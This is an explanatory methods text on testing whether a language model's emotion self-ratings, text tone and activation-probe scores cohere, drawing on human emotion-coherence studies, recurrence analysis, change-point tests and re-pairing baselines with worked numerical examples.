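Multidimensional recurrence quantification analysis counts how often a whole system returns to a state it has been in before. In *Multidimensional Recurrence Quantification Analysis (MdRQA) for the Analysis of Multidimensional Time-Series*, Wallot, Roepstorff and Mønster (2016) developed it for groups of people working together, but it applies to any set of time series measured at the same moments.

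The experimenter standardises each component and treats its value as one coordinate, so with three components, each turn is a point in three-dimensional space. Two turns count as recurrent if the distance between their points is below a chosen threshold, called the radius.

In this invented example, values are distances from each component's average, the radius is 0.5, and the probe has three possible series.

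| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tone of the text | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probe, matching | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probe, weakly related | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Probe, reversed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With the matching probe, turn 4 repeats turn 1, turn 5 repeats turn 2 and turn 6 repeats turn 3, so the recurrence rate is 3 out of 15 pairs of turns, or 20%. With the weakly related probe, the rate is zero because the probe's value has changed whenever the other two components return to an earlier value.

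The other three standard outputs describe repeated sequences. Determinism is the share of recurrences that belong to a longer repeated stretch. It is 100% for the matching probe because turns 4 to 6 repeat turns 1 to 3 in order. The other two outputs are the average and maximum lengths of these stretches, both three turns here.

The reversed probe also gives 20%, although it correlates with the self-rating at −1. Recurrence doesn't distinguish components that rise together from components that move in opposite directions, which is a serious drawback for research on coherence. The recurrence rate also depends on how the components change over the conversation. If all three rise steadily in step, every pair correlates perfectly, but each turn resembles only its neighbours.

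A recurrence rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Wallot and Leonardi (2018), in *Analyzing Multivariate Dynamics Using Cross-Recurrence Quantification Analysis (CRQA), Diagonal-Cross-Recurrence Profiles (DCRP)*, suggest repeating the analysis with shuffled series or comparing the result with the recurrence of each series alone. To compare three components with two, the radius also has to be about 1.22 times larger for three, because the typical distance between points grows with the square root of the number of components. With the same radius, adding a component will seem to reduce coherence.

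#### Evidence for and against using recurrence

Wallot, Roepstorff and Mønster tested their method on teams of three people folding origami boats, using each member's skin conductance. Recurrence measures for individuals and for pairs explained around 10% of the variance in how many boats a team built. Measures for all three members together explained more than 20% in the later sessions. This suggests that measuring a whole group can capture something that measuring its pairs misses, but the comparison involved 30 regressions (three group sizes, five sessions and two outcomes), so some of the differences could be due to chance.

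Tomashin, Gordon and Wallot (2026) compared recurrence with ordinary correlation at lag 0 in *Evaluating heart rate coupling with Multi-dimensional Recurrence Quantification Analysis (MdRQA) and Cross-Correlation*. They recorded the heart rates of 48 pairs of people drumming together and also matched the first drummer in each pair with someone from another pair.

| Measure | Real pairs | Re-matched pairs | Difference in standard deviations |
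|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | .18 | .01 | .71 |
| Recurrence rate | 14.9% | 13.8% | .41 |

Correlation separated the real pairs from the false ones better than recurrence did, even though most of the data violated its assumptions of normality and constant variance. But each analysis used only two series, so the study doesn't test the main advantage of recurrence, which is that it can handle more than two. For heart rates, Tomashin and colleagues recommend a radius that makes about 15% of points recurrent. They also advise against embedding, a step in many recurrence analyses that adds time-shifted copies of each series as extra dimensions.

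Wallot and Leonardi say that 10 to 30 data points can be enough for categorical or strongly patterned data, while other data may need hundreds or thousands. Ten turns form 45 pairs, and at a recurrence rate of 15%, about seven of those would be recurrent. Adding or removing one recurrence changes the rate by 2.2 percentage points, twice the difference between real and re-matched drummers. A single ten-turn conversation is therefore too short, but an average over a hundred such conversations could be informative.

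Using each token as a data point would provide enough data, but an analysis of 2,000 tokens would in practice compare several probes with each other, because only probes have a useful value at every token.

The original method also can't show which component changes first. *Lagged Multidimensional Recurrence Quantification Analysis for Determining Leader–Follower Relationships* later extended the method by adding lags, but searching for a lag requires still more data.

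### Change points

A third group of methods detects moments when several series change together. DeCon, a tool that psychologists developed for emotion data, slides a window along the series and checks whether each new point fits the pattern of the points before it. It can detect simultaneous jumps in the responses and increases in the correlation between them. When its developers applied it to bodily reactions to emotional stimuli, they found partial evidence of both, with large differences between people.

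These two kinds of change can occur separately. When a user writes that their dog has died, the self-rating, text and probe score may all drop at once and then fluctuate independently around their new averages. *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series* (Cabrieto, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2018) reports that general tools such as DeCon have less power to detect changes in correlation because they also respond to changes in averages and variability.

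Cabrieto, Tuerlinckx and colleagues therefore look for changes in the correlations alone:

1. Calculate every pairwise correlation in a window of 25 points.
2. Move the window forward one point at a time, which turns each pair into a series of correlations.
3. Divide these series into phases so that the correlations vary as little as possible within each phase.
4. Do the same with 1,000 randomly reordered copies of the data, and check whether the real correlations vary more, or whether dividing them into phases reduces the variance more.

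The method tests whether the correlations changed at all and estimates when they most likely did. In one simulated example, two series were unrelated for 100 points, correlated at .7 for 50, and were unrelated for another 100. The new test found the change, but three older tests missed it because they split the series only once. The data after the split included both the correlated phase and the unrelated phase that followed, and in one of these tests the correlation after the split was only .31.

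Cabrieto and colleagues also analysed the moods of a man with depression, who rated them up to ten times a day during a 239-day experiment in which he came off his antidepressant. He relapsed suddenly on day 127. All four tests detected that his moods had become more strongly correlated before the relapse, but their estimates of when this change happened ranged from day 76 to day 116.

The reordering step is a weakness for this kind of data because shuffling single moments removes autocorrelation. When two unrelated series each have a lag-one autocorrelation of .5, the correlation between them over 25 points has a standard deviation of about .27, but only about .20 after reordering, so the test can indicate a change where there is none. The false-positive rate was close to 5% in the simulations, but those used independent points, and mood ratings taken a few hours apart probably aren't independent.

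A ten-turn conversation is too short to fill one window. The simulations used baselines of 100 points and emotional events of 25 to 100 points. At one point per turn, a conversation that starts calmly, becomes emotional and calms down again would need at least 225 turns. Some real conversations are that long, but the model may drift into another character during them.

An experimenter who writes the user's messages doesn't have to search for the turn where the components change. If bad news always comes at turn 6, the experimenter can run a hundred short conversations, measure how far each component moves from turn 5 to turn 6, and check whether the conversations with the largest drop in one component also have the largest drop in the others.

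### Several probe scores from the same activations

Someone with access to a model's activations can score happiness, calm, fear and dozens of other states with almost no extra computation. These scores are all weighted sums of the same numbers, so treating each one as another component can be misleading. Two scores can correlate because of how the activations vary in general, even when the text has nothing to do with emotion.

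Let v and w be two probe directions, and let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which lists how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The correlation between the two scores is

r = vᵀSw / √[(vᵀSv)(wᵀSw)]

The numerator is the covariance of the scores, and the two terms under the root are their variances.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. The directions are v = (1, 1)/√2 and w = (1, −1)/√2, both of length one. They are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and it would be easy to assume that they measure unrelated things. But

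vᵀSw = (9 − 1)/2 = 4

vᵀSv = wᵀSw = (9 + 1)/2 = 5

r = 4/√(5 × 5) = .8

Both scores include the first activation with the same sign, and its variance is large enough to dominate them. The second activation moves the scores in opposite directions, but has a ninth of the variance.

Conversely, with the same activations, the scores for directions (1, 1) and (1, −9) are uncorrelated, even though the directions have a cosine similarity of −.62. The angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to how their scores will correlate.

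Several overlapping probes can easily distort a system-wide index. Suppose an experiment has ten probe scores, one self-rating and one rating of the text. These make 66 pairs, 45 of which are between probes. If the probes correlate with each other at .6 and all the other correlations are zero, the average correlation is .41. The system would look fairly coherent on this index, even though neither the self-rating nor the text rating correlated with any probe score.

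### Separate sources, rescaling and random directions

The simplest remedy is to take each component from a separate source: one probe score, one self-rating and one rating of the text by a different model. Experimenters can then report correlations between probes separately, so that scores read directly from the same activations don't dominate the result. The components still aren't independent, because the model also computes its words and self-ratings from its activations. Taking one probe from an early layer and another from a later one only partly separates the scores, since each layer adds to the same residual stream and much of the earlier information remains.

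**Rescaling the activations** by their covariance, also called whitening, gives them all a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between them. The correlation between two scores then equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. In the example, dividing the first activation by 3 is enough to lower the correlation between the scores from .8 to 0. When activations correlate with each other, dividing each one by its own standard deviation leaves those correlations in place, so the experimenter has to multiply the activations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix S.

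With 4,000 activations, S contains about eight million different numbers, and estimating them requires well over 4,000 independent observations. With fewer than 4,000, S has no inverse, and the experimenter has to stabilise it, for instance by adding a small constant to every variance. Whitening also amplifies activations that hardly vary, which may be mostly noise.

The choice of text for estimating S matters even more. If S comes from the experiment itself, two directions at right angles will have a correlation of exactly zero in those data, even if the conversations made the model's happy and calm scores rise together. Estimating S from separate, emotionally neutral text is safer. Any correlation beyond the cosine then reflects how the activations in the experiment differ from those in the neutral text.

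**Random directions** show how strongly scores correlate when the directions have no particular meaning. The experimenter draws many random pairs of directions, scores the same conversations along each pair, and compares the sizes of the resulting correlations with that of the pair being studied. With 4,000 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, the typical correlation is about .016, but it rises to about .15 if one activation has a standard deviation 30 times that of the others.

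However, random directions may be too easy a comparison. A probe built from the difference between two groups of texts tends to point in the direction where activations vary most, while a random direction has no such tendency. A stricter control is to assign the labels "happy" and "sad" to the training texts at random and build the probe in the usual way. If the same activation dominates in all the training texts, and the experimenter doesn't rescale the directions, the scores from two such meaningless probes will usually correlate close to +1 or −1.

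Control probes trained on shuffled labels can be too strict a test. If the training texts differ mainly in emotion, even randomly chosen groups will differ somewhat in how happy their writing is, and some of the control probes will partly measure happiness. Probes for unrelated contrasts, such as formal and informal writing, avoid this as long as the formal texts aren't sadder on average.

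## Choosing comparison conditions

A positive correlation shows that two components of an emotion change together, but not why. A sad film scene makes most viewers feel and look sad, so feeling and expression would correlate even if nothing inside the viewer connected them. Similarly, a sad prompt can lower both a language model's self-rating and its probe score through separate computations.

With a large sample, even a weak correlation can also differ significantly from zero. With 1,000 independent pairs, a correlation of .07 is significant at the 5% level. It is more useful to test whether the correlation is higher than it would be without a link inside the subject, or without an emotion.

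Testing whether a correlation differs between two conditions usually takes more data than testing whether it differs from zero in one. About 47 independent pairs of measurements give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of .40 from zero, but distinguishing .40 in one condition from .30 in another takes about 1,200 pairs in each. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces the number needed.

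### The re-pairing baseline

Mauss and colleagues describe three ways to judge a cross-correlation such as .22. A researcher can test it against zero, compare it with conventional effect sizes (.22 counts as medium), or compare it with the correlation between signals from randomly paired participants. They consider random pairing the most stringent test.

Suppose Anna and Ben watch the same film in separate rooms. A researcher correlates Anna's dial ratings with Ben's skin conductance at the same seconds of the film. Anna's feelings can't affect Ben's sweat glands, so any correlation beyond chance comes from something they have in common, mainly the film. The average correlation over many such pairs is the re-pairing baseline.

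The researcher has to process the re-paired series exactly like the real ones. If the real analysis keeps the largest of 21 lagged correlations, the baseline must do so too, and chance peaks then inflate both. (Series borrowed from another subject can also serve as surrogates in a significance test.)

With a language model, completions of the same prompt take the place of viewers of the same film:

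1. Sample several replies to each prompt.
2. Average the probe score over each reply, then ask for a self-rating in a copy of the conversation that includes the reply.
3. Correlate each completion's rating with its own probe score. This is the matched correlation.
4. Correlate each completion's rating with the probe score from a different completion of the same prompt, and average over all such pairings.

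A score taken at the end of the prompt is the same for every completion of that prompt, and so is an expected rating computed before the reply. Re-pairing would change nothing if either were used.

Suppose an experimenter samples ten completions of each of 100 prompts. Ratings and scores from the same completion correlate at .45, and the correlation is .40 when each rating is re-paired with the score from another completion of the same prompt. Most of the .45 then comes from differences between prompts. A model with the same differences between prompts would still have produced .40 if its ratings and scores varied independently within every prompt.

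The difference of .05 looks negligible, but its size depends on how much the completions differ. Let w be the share of the variance that lies within prompts, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both measures. The correlation between rating and score within prompts is then

r_within = (matched r − re-paired r)/w

| Share of variance within prompts | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|
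| 50% | .10 |
| 20% | .25 |
| 5% | 1.00 |

In the last row, rating and score are perfectly correlated from one completion to the next, but the completions are so alike that this adds only .05 to the overall correlation. Experimenters should therefore report the within-prompt variance along with the difference.

Generating more completions per prompt also makes the estimate of the difference more precise. If half the variance is within prompts, the standard error of the difference falls from about .05 with two completions per prompt to about .017 with ten. The difference contains much the same information as the within-prompt slope in a multilevel model, which is better if slopes vary between prompts.

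Re-pairing is harder to interpret for whole conversations with a simulated user, because the user responds to the model. By turn 5, the user may be cheerful in one run and annoyed in another on the same topic. Any correlation these messages cause will then increase the difference instead of the baseline. Writing all the user's messages in advance avoids this, although some will fit the model's replies badly.

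The experimenter could also pair conversations on different topics. The baseline then includes only what all the conversations share, such as a trend over turns, so the effect of each topic remains in the difference. This is the only version possible for a single model in Martorell and Bianchi's data, because each model had one conversation per topic.

### What re-pairing discards

Re-pairing can remove real coherence along with the false kind. If a scene makes Anna sad and her sadness makes her frown, her feelings and expressions are coherent in the sense theorists mean. But if the scene also makes Ben sad and makes him frown, a baseline that pairs Anna's feelings with Ben's expressions will include this coherence. If all viewers responded identically, the matched and re-paired correlations would be equal, even if each viewer's feelings directly caused their expressions. A model running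 at temperature 0 is close to this case because its completions of a given prompt are practically identical.

The .40 in the example could therefore come from an internal state that the prompt evokes or from two unconnected responses to the prompt. The remaining .05 measures only whether a completion with a higher probe score than others of the same prompt also tends to have a higher self-rating. The human equivalent is whether someone who feels sadder than the other viewers during a scene also frowns more.

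For a comparison with people, .45 is the more suitable number, because the human averages also include everything that the films evoked.

Re-pairing one subject's feelings with another's expressions is more informative when the subjects respond differently to the same event. Suppose Anna and Ben watch a football match and support opposing teams, so a goal that delights Anna upsets Ben. If their faces reflect their feelings, Anna's pleasure should correlate negatively with Ben's smiles. If their faces only respond to the excitement on screen, the correlation should be positive. An experimenter can run the same test on a language model by giving the match result to two characters who support opposing teams.

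Even the .05 could arise without an internal emotional state, since the model may be rating the mood of its own reply. To test this, the experimenter can give the transcript to a different model, which has no access to the first model's activations, and ask how happy the assistant seems. If its ratings correlate with the probe score as strongly as the self-ratings do, the self-ratings provide no information beyond what a reader could infer from the text.

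Martorell and Bianchi cite Singh and colleagues (2026), who found that classifiers given only the input matched several results that had seemed to show introspection. Using more than one outside reader helps, because a poor one would make the self-ratings look like evidence of introspection.

### Are people more coherent when they are emotional?

If coherence is a defining feature of emotion, it should increase when an emotion begins and decrease when it ends. In a 2023 study, Constantinou and colleagues tested this with 79 participants, who rated how pleasant they felt before, during and after neutral, pleasant and unpleasant film clips.

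Coherence with feeling increased from the waiting period to the emotional clips for skin conductance and both facial muscles, but not for heart rate. After the clips, it returned to its earlier level only for the frown muscle, so only one of the four pairs showed the full pattern.

The review by Mauss and colleagues gives the average correlations during the clips.

| Pleasantness with | Neutral clips | Unpleasant clips | Pleasant clips |
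|---|---|---|---|
| Frown muscle | −.10 | −.47 | −.24 |
| Smile muscle | .11 | .16 | .30 |
| Skin conductance | −.04 | −.11 | −.07 |

The facial correlations were stronger in the emotional clips than in the neutral ones. The correlations in the neutral clips may be due to chance, because the researchers kept the most negative correlation for the frown muscle and the most positive for the smile muscle. A neutral film is a better comparison than a waiting period, as the skin conductance results show. Coherence between skin conductance and feeling increased when the emotional clips began, but it was not significantly higher than in the neutral clips, so watching any film may be enough to raise it.

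The Japanese study by Saito and colleagues also compared neutral and emotional clips. Mauss and colleagues conclude from this study and the Cypriot one that coherence is broadly similar in neutral and emotional states, except in the Cypriot study's facial results.

This could mean that coherence isn't specific to emotion, or that the neutral clips weren't neutral. The Japanese participants rated a clip of abstract shapes about as negatively as a scene in which a boy's father has just died. The Cypriot participants rated their neutral clips 5.8 for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the midpoint, but 3.9 for arousal, some way above the minimum. Mauss and colleagues suggest that such clips may be boring, which is itself unpleasant, and doubt that a completely neutral state is possible.

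Finding higher coherence in the emotional condition wouldn't settle the matter either. Feelings vary less during a dull film, so measurement noise makes up more of the variance. Suppose the true feeling and the true expression always match perfectly, and each measurement has a noise variance of 1. If the variance of the feeling is 1 in an emotional film and .25 in a neutral one, the expected correlations are

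1/(1 + 1) = .50 and .25/(.25 + 1) = .20

The link is equally strong in both films. Correcting for measurement error removes the observed difference, but the experimenter must estimate reliability separately for each condition.

### Intensity and suppression in people

The strict latent view predicts more coherence as emotions get stronger, but only two of the five studies in the review by Mauss and colleagues found this. Brown and colleagues (2020) found higher coherence between feeling and physiology during one intense film clip than during three milder ones. With only one intense clip, something other than its intensity could have caused the difference. In the 2005 film study, women who felt more amused had higher coherence between behaviour and physiology, with a similar but weaker pattern for sadness. This is a correlation between people, so another difference between them could explain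 it.

The findings on neutral clips also fit poorly with the prediction, because coherence should be lowest when there is hardly any emotion.

Suppression experiments are more useful in one respect, because researchers decide who has to hide an emotion. Gross (1998) showed 120 people a disgusting film. He told one group to behave so that an observer wouldn't know they felt anything, and another to think about the film in a way that would stop them from feeling anything. A control group just watched. Both instructions reduced visible emotion. The instruction to think differently also reduced felt disgust, while the instruction to hide emotion increased activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

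Gross measured the strength of each component separately. Two later experiments in the review by Mauss and colleagues measured coherence:

- In the 2014 study of conversations between strangers by Butler and colleagues, those with instructions to suppress their emotions had lower coherence between feeling and behaviour, and between feeling and heart rate, than the control group.
- Dan-Glauser and Gross (2013) showed emotional pictures to two groups of 37 women. Coherence was lower when the women hid their expressions, and also when they tried to suppress their bodily responses. Instructions to accept their emotions made no difference.

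The review lists a third experiment in its table of studies but leaves it out of its summary of these results. Lohani and colleagues (2018) showed a sad film to 120 adults and found that instructions to suppress or accept emotions had no effect on coherence. Two of the three experiments therefore support the idea that suppression lowers coherence.

A flatter face varies less, which could by itself lower the correlation between feeling and behaviour. But less facial variation can't explain the lower correlation between feeling and heart rate. Given Gross's result, that correlation may be lower because the effort of hiding an emotion causes bodily changes unrelated to the feeling.

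It is less clear whether hiding an emotion also changes the feeling. According to *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024), one reason may be that experiments haven't consistently compared suppression with a control condition in the same people. This comparison is easy with a language model because researchers can run every prompt both with and without the instruction to suppress emotion.

### Comparison conditions for a language model

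Each condition below tests a different alternative to emotion-specific coherence between the self-rating and the probe score.

| Condition | What the experimenter does | Result that counts against emotion-specific coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tasks | Uses the same rating question and probe in unemotional conversations | Coherence is as high as in emotional conversations |
| Graded intensity | Writes mild, moderate and severe versions of the same event | Coherence doesn't increase with severity |
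| Hidden emotion | Tells the model to keep its replies neutral | Good and bad news no longer produce different probe scores or self-ratings |
| Non-emotional rating | Compares a formality rating with a formality probe | The formality pair is as coherent as the happiness pair |
| Rating of the user | Asks how happy the user seems | This rating correlates with the assistant's probe score as strongly as the self-rating does |

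People don't reliably pass the first two tests. A model that fails them may lack emotion-specific coherence, but failing wouldn't distinguish it from the people in these studies.

**Neutral tasks** need checking in advance. Martorell and Bianchi chose 60 everyday topics meant not to favour any particular emotional state. They include shelf installation and laundry, but also burnout recovery, a noisy neighbour and life after a breakup. This range is reasonable for a varied set of conversations, but only some of the topics would work as a neutral control. An experimenter could have people or another model rate the topics first, then discard any that seem boring as well as any that seem upsetting.

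A **graded intensity** comparison uses mild, moderate and severe events, such as a user's dog having a thorn in its paw, needing an operation or dying. Each level needs several events, and the experimenter should calculate coherence separately for each level. Pooling the levels would produce a correlation just because severe events lower both measures. Many ratings of severe events may be close to 0, which leaves little variation to correlate and can make coherence seem to fall.

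**Hidden emotion** requires careful wording, because a model told to seem neutral may also give neutral self-ratings. An instruction based on Gross's might be "Write so that no reader could tell your mood, but answer rating questions accurately." The experimenter should first check that the replies are neutral. If the probe score still falls after bad news, it reflects more than the tone of the reply, though it might reflect the content of the news. If the score no longer falls, the probe may measure expressed tone, or the instruction may have changed the state itself, as thinking differently about the film reduced disgust in people.

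**Non-emotional ratings** show whether the model is simply good at rating its own text. Martorell and Bianchi asked about formality and length but had no formality probe, so they couldn't compare coherence for formality with coherence for happiness. An experiment with both probes and both ratings produces four correlations, as in these invented results:

| | Happiness probe | Formality probe |
|---|---|---|
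| Happiness rating | .40 | .05 |
| Formality rating | .05 | .40 |

Each rating correlates with its own probe, so the ratings are specific to what the question asks about. But happiness is no more coherent than formality, so the result is not evidence that emotion is special. If all four correlations were .40, the ratings would not even be specific.

The length question also helps check whether the model can use the 0-to-9 scale reliably, because the experimenter can compare its ratings with the actual token count. If the two don't correlate, the model may be unable to use the scale, and a low correlation for happiness would be weak evidence against emotion coherence.

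**Ratings of the user** test whose emotion the measures reflect. Since self-ratings and user ratings were related in Martorell and Bianchi's data, a useful check is how much of the correlation between self-rating and probe score remains when the user rating is held constant. If both ratings correlate with the score at .40 and with each other at .70, the remaining correlation is

(.40 − .70 × .40)/√[(1 − .70²)(1 − .40²)] = .18

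If nothing remained, the measures could still be coherent about emotion, but there would be no evidence that the emotion was the assistant's.

Mauss and colleagues suggest two more comparisons that work with language models. The first is with demanding but unemotional states, such as cognitive effort. An experimenter could give the model a hard logic puzzle and an easy one to see whether difficulty alone makes the rating and the probe score move together. The second is between different ways of evoking the same emotion. An experimenter could make a conversation sad through the user's news, through a story the model has to continue, or by telling the model to be sad. If coherence appears only when an instruction names the emotion, the model may just be applying the word "sad" to both its reply and its rating.
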